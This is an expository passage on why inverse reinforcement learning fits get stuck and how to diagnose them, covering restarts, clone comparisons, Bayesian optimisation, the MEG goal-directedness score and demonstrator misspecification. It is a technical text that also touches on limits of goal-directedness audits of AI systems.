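The average-features start also can't replace a likelihood fit when there is only one reward. Snoswell and colleagues recommend shifting the features so that their overall average is zero. With a single cluster, the starting weights are then all zero, because they reflect only how a cluster differs from the rest.

### How the start can decide where the fit ends

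An unrepresentative trajectory only adds some iterations if the full loss is convex, but with a neural reward it can determine the result. In the earlier example of a network with a bump, a fit that begins on the first rise stops at a reward of 0.5 for Right and never reaches the second, which contains the correct value of 1.39.

Fitting one trajectory by gradient descent from a small weight doesn't solve this, because that fit climbs the same bump. But a single trajectory's likelihood may take little enough compute to evaluate at many widely spaced weights. Suppose the analyst does this for a trajectory of ten independent choices. If seven or more are Right, the best-fitting reward is above 0.5, so the search has to end on the second rise, and the full fit can then reach 1.39. If six or fewer are Right, the best-fitting reward is also available at or near the first rise, and the full fit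 may start there. A demonstrator who picks Right 80 per cent of the time will pick it six or fewer times in about 12 per cent of such trajectories.

The analyst can reduce this risk by fitting a separate start to each of three trajectories and keeping the start that leads to the lowest loss on the full data. If the trajectories are independent and come from the same policy, the chance that all three contain six or fewer choices of Right is below 0.2 per cent. If the demonstrator is still learning, however, earlier trajectories come from older policies. If every trajectory follows row C of the earlier grid, three trajectories constrain the rewards in the other rows no better than one does.

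## Telling a stuck fit from a wrong model or too little data

A poor fitted reward can have at least four causes. The outer loop may have stopped at a local minimum, or the inner loop may have stopped before the policy was fully trained. The demonstrator may not choose the way the model assumes, or the demonstrations may contain too little information to determine the reward. Restarting from better parameters helps only with a local minimum, so finding the cause first is worthwhile. An analyst can run four checks, and the table shows the usual result for each cause.

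| Check | Local minimum | Unfinished policy training | Wrong demonstrator model | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the loss with a clone's | Higher than the clone's | Higher once the policy trains fully | Often the same | The same |
| Restart the fit | Final losses differ | Losses differ even from one start | Losses agree | Losses agree, rewards differ |
| Fit a known reward | A start at that reward ends lower | Loss rises from that reward | Works on synthetic data only | Losses agree, reward is wrong |
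| Retrain from new states | Often fails from old states too | Longer training helps | No fixed pattern | Works from old states, fails from new |

Published experiments support only parts of the table, namely restarts when information is missing, simulations with a known reward, and retraining from new starting states. The comparison with a clone, the run that starts at the known reward and most of the other entries rest on reasoning about how the losses work. Two causes can also occur together, and one may then hide the other.

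### Comparing the fit with a clone

No reward can have a lower likelihood loss than the best possible clone, so training a flexible clone on the same demonstrations estimates the lowest loss a fit could reach. The clone needs all the information that the reward's policy can use, including the time step. Overfitting is acceptable because the clone is used only to estimate the lowest possible training loss. If the reward fit has a lower loss than the clone, the clone needs more training.

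In the example of the network with a bump, the fit stops at a loss of 0.574, while a clone made by counting has a loss of 0.500. A better policy therefore exists, but the fit may not be stuck, because a restricted reward, such as one that depends only on the state, can leave a gap even at its global minimum. If a larger reward network closes the gap, the original network was either too restricted or stuck, and restarts can help tell which.

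The analyst has to train the policy fully before computing the loss. In the earlier example, where the inner loop gets only halfway, the half-trained policy has a loss of 0.500, the same as the clone's. Training the policy fully on the same reward raises the loss to 0.615, which shows that the inner loop had not finished.

A gap can also come from the choice of loss. The min-max fit in the two-state example gives almost no probability to the demonstrator's gamble on b, although the loss is convex and so has no suboptimal local minima.

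If there is no gap, restarts can't improve the training likelihood, but the demonstrator model could still be wrong. Every clone that gives all actions some probability is soft-optimal when the reward is its own log-policy, so a flexible reward model can fit a bad planner as closely as a good one.

### Restarting the fit

The analyst repeats the fit from several random parameter settings and from the clone, then compares the final losses. Different losses suggest local minima, but sampling noise in the inner loop can produce the same spread, so the analyst should also repeat the fit from one starting point with different random seeds. A run on a plateau can also look stuck for tens of thousands of iterations, so the analyst should continue the worst runs for longer.

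If a few restarts agree, that is only weak evidence that they found the best solution. If 10 per cent of starting points lead to the best solution, all ten of ten random restarts will miss it 35 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 restarts to bring that risk below 5 per cent. In a large environment, each restart repeats the whole training process. The clone is a useful extra start because it doesn't depend on luck in the same way. If it ends at a clearly lower loss than every random start, the random starts probably got stuck.

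When fits from different initialisations reach the same loss but different rewards, the demonstrations don't contain enough information to determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* reports an example with 10 states and five actions, in which the fit used the demonstrator's exact policy and started from six random initialisations. The learned policy was close to the true one, but the learned reward was not. More demonstrations from the same environment could not have helped, because the fit already used the whole policy.

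Picking the lowest loss is also a poor way to choose between fits whose losses are nearly equal, as Snoswell and colleagues' results on demonstrators with several goals showed. Before comparing two rewards, the analyst has to allow for constants and potential shaping, which change the reward values but not the behaviour. One way is to compare the policies the rewards produce, both in the original environment and after a change such as the courier's new bridge.

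### Fitting a known reward

An analyst can test the whole procedure on synthetic data by picking a reward, computing its soft-optimal policy and sampling as many demonstrations as the real dataset contains. The analyst then runs the fit twice, once from the usual starting parameters and once from the known reward.

The known reward usually won't have the lowest loss on the sample. Suppose the known reward for Right is 1.39 and seven of ten sampled choices are Right. The best-fitting reward is then 0.85, with a loss of 0.611, while the known reward has a loss of 0.639. With n independent demonstrations and d parameters that behaviour can determine, sampling error makes the lowest loss about d/(2n) below the known reward's loss on average, or 0.05 here. A run that starts at the known reward should therefore settle nearby at a slightly lower loss.

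If the loss rises instead, the gradient is wrong or the step size is too large. If the run from the usual start ends at a much higher loss than the run from the known reward, it got stuck. If both runs reach the same loss but the recovered reward is still wrong, the analyst can repeat the test with ten times as many demonstrations. The error will shrink if the sample was too small, but not if part of the reward can't be identified in that environment.

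Synthetic demonstrators follow the model by construction. If the fit works on their data but fails on real data, a wrong demonstrator model is a likely cause, although the synthetic reward may have been easier to learn. Testing several synthetic rewards, including the one fitted to the real data, reduces that risk. The analyst can also simulate a demonstrator who violates the model's assumptions, for example by planning only a few steps ahead, and measure how much the fitted reward changes.

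On small problems, researchers can check a neural fit against a convex method, which can't get stuck in a local minimum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reformulates Ng and Russell's method so that researchers can enter it in CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation, without writing a solver. The method assumes an optimal demonstrator and minimises a different objective, so its result doesn't bound the likelihood loss. Researchers can still use it to see whether the neural fit has produced a very different policy.

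### Retraining from new starting states

In the last check, the analyst freezes the learned reward and trains new policies on it, some from the original starting states and some from new ones. If a new policy does the task badly, the analyst compares its return under the learned reward with the demonstrator's. A lower return means the policy needs more training, and a higher one means the reward is wrong.

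A reward that works from the old states but not from the new ones probably gives poor guidance in places the demonstrations never covered. But the analyst should train for longer before concluding that the reward is at fault, since longer training largely fixed this problem for AIRL on Szot and colleagues' simplest task. Even success from the new states doesn't rule out potential shaping, which does harm only when the dynamics change.

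### Searching the whole reward space

If the reward has only two or three parameters, the analyst can search their whole range instead of following a gradient from a few starts. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian optimisation, which is designed for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the losses computed so far, a statistical model that predicts the loss at untried parameters and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then picks the parameters with the highest expected improvement, trains a policy for them, computes the loss and updates the model.

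A standard Gaussian process assumes that nearby parameters have similar losses and that distant ones have little to do with each other. This suits IRL badly, because two rewards that differ by a large constant are far apart but have the same loss. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe each reward by how strongly it favours the demonstrations over random behaviour. For a demonstration with return R, they sample M random trajectories with the same starting state and length, and compute

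ρ = exp(R) / ( exp(R) + Σ exp(R′) )

where the sum is over the returns R′ of the random trajectories. With K demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of K such numbers, and the Gaussian process uses the distances between these lists.

Potential shaping changes a return only through the first and last states. All the trajectories start in the same state, so its effect cancels, and discounting makes the last state's effect negligible if the trajectories are long. In the courier example, the river route has a return of −3 and the hill route −4, so ρ is 0.73 for a river trip compared with one hill trip. The shaped reward leaves both returns unchanged, so ρ stays the same. But ρ depends only on the sampled trajectories. In one experiment, K was 10 and M was 5, so any two rewards with the same returns on those 60 trajectories would have given the same ρ, even if they led to different behaviour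 elsewhere.

The table gives the share of runs that reached the demonstrator's return and, in brackets, the average number of iterations needed. The grid has 6 × 6 squares with coins to collect. The road network, from the Swedish town of Borlänge, has 20,199 states, and its drivers are simulated. Bayesian IRL explores the possible rewards by a random walk.

| Method | Grid | Roads | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
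| Bayesian optimisation with ρ | 70% (16) | 100% (2) | 80% (51) |
| Bayesian optimisation, standard distances | 50% (30) | 80% (9.5) | 20% (28) |
| Bayesian IRL | 80% (631) | 80% (98) | – |
| AIRL | 70% (70) | 100% (80) | 80% (90) |
| Guided cost learning | 40% (278) | 80% (375) | 0% |

Using ρ helped most in the maze. Comparing iteration counts exaggerates the advantage over AIRL and guided cost learning, whose iterations take less computation because they don't train a policy to completion. The search doesn't guarantee a global minimum. It failed in 30 per cent of the grid runs, which had a budget of 100 trials and deliberately poor initial points.

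In several environments, the search found rewards that fitted the demonstrations better than the true one. Sampling error alone can cause this, but it was harmful in a task with the Fetch robot arm, where the success rate fell as the search went on. The reward in that task penalised every step on which the gripper was further than a threshold distance from the target. The reward found at iteration 90 had a lower loss than the one found at iteration 11, but its threshold was so large that the gripper no longer had to approach the target. Each loss was an average over three policy training runs, so training noise may have contributed to the difference in loss.

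The Fetch task also had several separate regions of high likelihood. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that such regions make it hard for traditional methods to find the true reward, but they couldn't test AIRL or guided cost learning on this task because the available code was incompatible.

None of the four experiments fitted more than three parameters. For the maze, the team replaced an earlier study's neural reward with the target's two coordinates, and they leave rewards with many parameters to future work. A network has thousands of weights, and every trial requires a new policy, so for a neural reward this search may be practical for tuning two or three weights on top of fixed features.

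The team also tried deep maximum entropy IRL on the grid, where it failed to reach the demonstrator's return across multiple trials. They don't diagnose the failure. Because the grid has only 36 squares, an exact inner loop and a comparison with a clone would have taken little computation and could have shown whether the optimisation was at fault.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A stuck fit matters more when someone uses the likelihood as a measurement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well the best utility function, which corresponds to the reward, predicts a system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. MacDermott and colleagues want such a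 measure because many concerns about harm from AI involve systems that pursue goals.

For a system with policy π,

MEG = max over U and β of E over π [ Σₜ ( log p(aₜ | sₜ; U, β) + log |A| ) ]

where p is the soft-optimal policy for utility U, and |A| is the number of actions. MacDermott and colleagues multiply by β where the earlier formulas divide by it, so here a larger β makes the choices less random. The second term makes the score zero if the utility predicts no better than random guessing. In the two-action example, random guessing has a loss of 0.693 and the best reward has a loss of 0.500, so MEG is 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same number for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69. So does a mouse that always runs away, because β may also be negative.

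With a neural utility function, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm follows the same kind of gradient as neural IRL and may not reach the global maximum, so they describe the result as a lower bound. If an exact fit gets stuck, the goal-directedness score is too low by the amount the likelihood loss exceeds its minimum, and the system looks less goal-directed than it is. An auditor who approved every system scoring below some threshold could approve one only because the optimiser had failed.

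Adjusting β removes some local minima. In the example with the bump, the reward for Right got stuck at 0.5, but multiplying β by 2.8 has the same effect as raising that reward to 1.39. Adjusting β can't help if the utility peaks in the wrong place.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units represented the unknown utility of each square.

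In one experiment, the goal region was one to four squares long, and the system tested was the optimal policy for each version. The table gives MEG under the environment's own reward and under the learned utility.

| Goal squares | Environment's reward | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This explains most of the fall in the middle column. The learned utility keeps a high score because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than one that rewards the whole goal. That utility is too narrow, since the agent would have gained just as much from the other goal squares. This error isn't a failure of optimisation,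 because the value of the squares the agent ignores can't be inferred from its behaviour.

With one goal square, however, the learned utility scores lower than the environment's reward. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent any reward on 40 squares, as long as its inputs distinguish them. The best network would then score at least 37.8, so the average run missed the maximum by at least 3.5, or 9 per cent. This is an inference from the results, not a claim by MacDermott and colleagues.

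The missing 9 per cent could come from local maxima or from stopping too early. For an optimal policy, the score approaches its maximum only as β grows without limit, so a run can keep improving slowly for a long time. Longer runs, or a run that starts at the environment's reward, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

The scores for the learned utility are averages over several random initialisations. An average shows how well the optimiser typically does, but the highest score is a better estimate of MEG, because every run with an exact inner loop gives a valid lower bound and the highest bound is the tightest. If three runs scored 31, 34 and 38, their average would be 34.3, but MEG would be at least 38. The environment's reward is also a valid candidate, so its score of 37.8 is a better bound than 34.3.

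Taking the highest-scoring run is safe in CliffWorld because the policy is known exactly. With a limited number of recorded trajectories, that run might have fitted noise, so the auditor should choose the utility using one part of the data and score it on another.

### Goal-directedness in larger systems

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional environments. Computing it also requires running different policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone isn't enough. The score also depends on which variables the utility is defined over. If a flexible enough utility is defined over a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

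Later work on language models measures goal-directedness without searching for a utility. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with the performance it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest tower and still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. Because this method doesn't fit a utility, there is no fit to get stuck, but the evaluator has to name the goal in advance.

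*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on text maps of grid mazes. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and among denser walls, even though its goal was the same. A low behavioural score can therefore reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal.

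In another test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. An IRL fit to those moves might include a reward for keys, even though the moves could just be mistakes. Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small models that decode information from a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference.

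MEG depends on the variables and utilities that the analyst chooses, but once these are fixed, the score has a definite maximum, and an optimiser that misses it gives the wrong answer. This holds even if, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or internal mechanisms.

### When the demonstrator model is wrong

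In another CliffWorld experiment, the policy took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. With ε at 0.1, MEG was only 2.4 under the environment's reward but 26.1 under the learned utility. A wrong model of mistakes may explain part of this difference. A soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this policy chose its random actions without regard to how much reward they would lose.

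Suppose a system makes two decisions, each between two options, and chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time in both. A mistake costs 1 in one decision and 20 in the other. With the true costs and the best β, MEG is 0.41. With equal costs it is 0.74, because that utility predicts both error rates exactly. Perfect optimisation therefore selects the wrong utility. Starting the fit at the true costs wouldn't help, because it would move away from them and its loss would fall by 0.32. With plenty of data, such a fall is too large to be sampling error.

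Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans argue that if the model of how people choose is wrong, the reward that best predicts their actions may be wrong too. Human values never appear directly in the data, so the optimisation selects only for accurate predictions of the recorded actions.

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last. Delay slightly reduces the payoff, so a perfectly rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes near-optimal choices assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, never assigns this a high probability. Steinhardt and Evans used Bayesian inference over a few parameters, so a stuck fit doesn't explain the first model's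 error.

Errors in the planning model are especially likely to mislead reward inference when plans are long. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right reward can predict all 100, but a small error in how it models planning could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the likelihood would then favour the wrong reward.

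A reward model can predict behaviour correctly and still misrepresent the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if an effective treatment existed. A reward for smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes might not be serving his values. One could reply that Bob does prefer to smoke and is mistaken about his own preferences. Observing him smoke, in any number of environments, wouldn't settle that disagreement.

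*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) argues that some misspecification is unavoidable, because no simple model can capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. Findings from psychology, or models learned from data, can reduce the mismatch but not remove it. Skalse derives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each of the standard behavioural models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. These conditions apply to any algorithm that uses the model, so a better optimiser or starting point doesn't change them. He also notes that the errors matter less for imitation, where the inferred preferences only have to help the learner imitate.

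A better starting point can lead the fit to a lower minimum of the same loss, but it can't correct the demonstrator model, add a feature that the records lack, or determine the reward where no demonstration or policy reaches. When a wrong reward has the lowest loss, as may have happened in the Fetch task, better optimisation can make the result worse.

### Records that could reveal human values

More records of the same kind may not help an analyst learn what people value, because the records have to follow a person long enough to include the result of a plan. Online services have vast numbers of short records, but these may not show whether two people who do different things on the same day have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Even a browsing history that covers months of study may not include the exam the person was studying for.

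The records must also include everything that affected the choice. Suppose someone goes to one corner of a room to fetch a key and then to another corner to open a chest. If the data don't show whether the person has the key, the fit may wrongly assign a reward to the first corner. A clone trained on the same data lacks the same information, so comparing the losses wouldn't reveal the problem. Leaving out beliefs can cause the same problem, because a courier who takes the long route may enjoy it or may not know about the shortcut.

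Video and text pose a problem before the reward fit begins, because they don't come divided into states and actions. For example, if a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, someone has to decide whether this counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values. A program that classifies the actions builds in an answer to that question.

Varied data helps separate a person's values from other influences on their behaviour. Someone who behaves one way at work and another way at home may be following a social norm in one of them. Older records may reflect values the person no longer holds. Mistakes can also be informative. Ramponi and colleagues point out that an expert may visit only a small part of the environment, whereas a driver still learning a circuit shows how they respond to many more situations, including dangerous ones.

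Because people share many values, an analyst with few records of one person can start from a prior learned from other people. But the prior would be least reliable for someone with unusual values, and those few records may not be enough to correct it.
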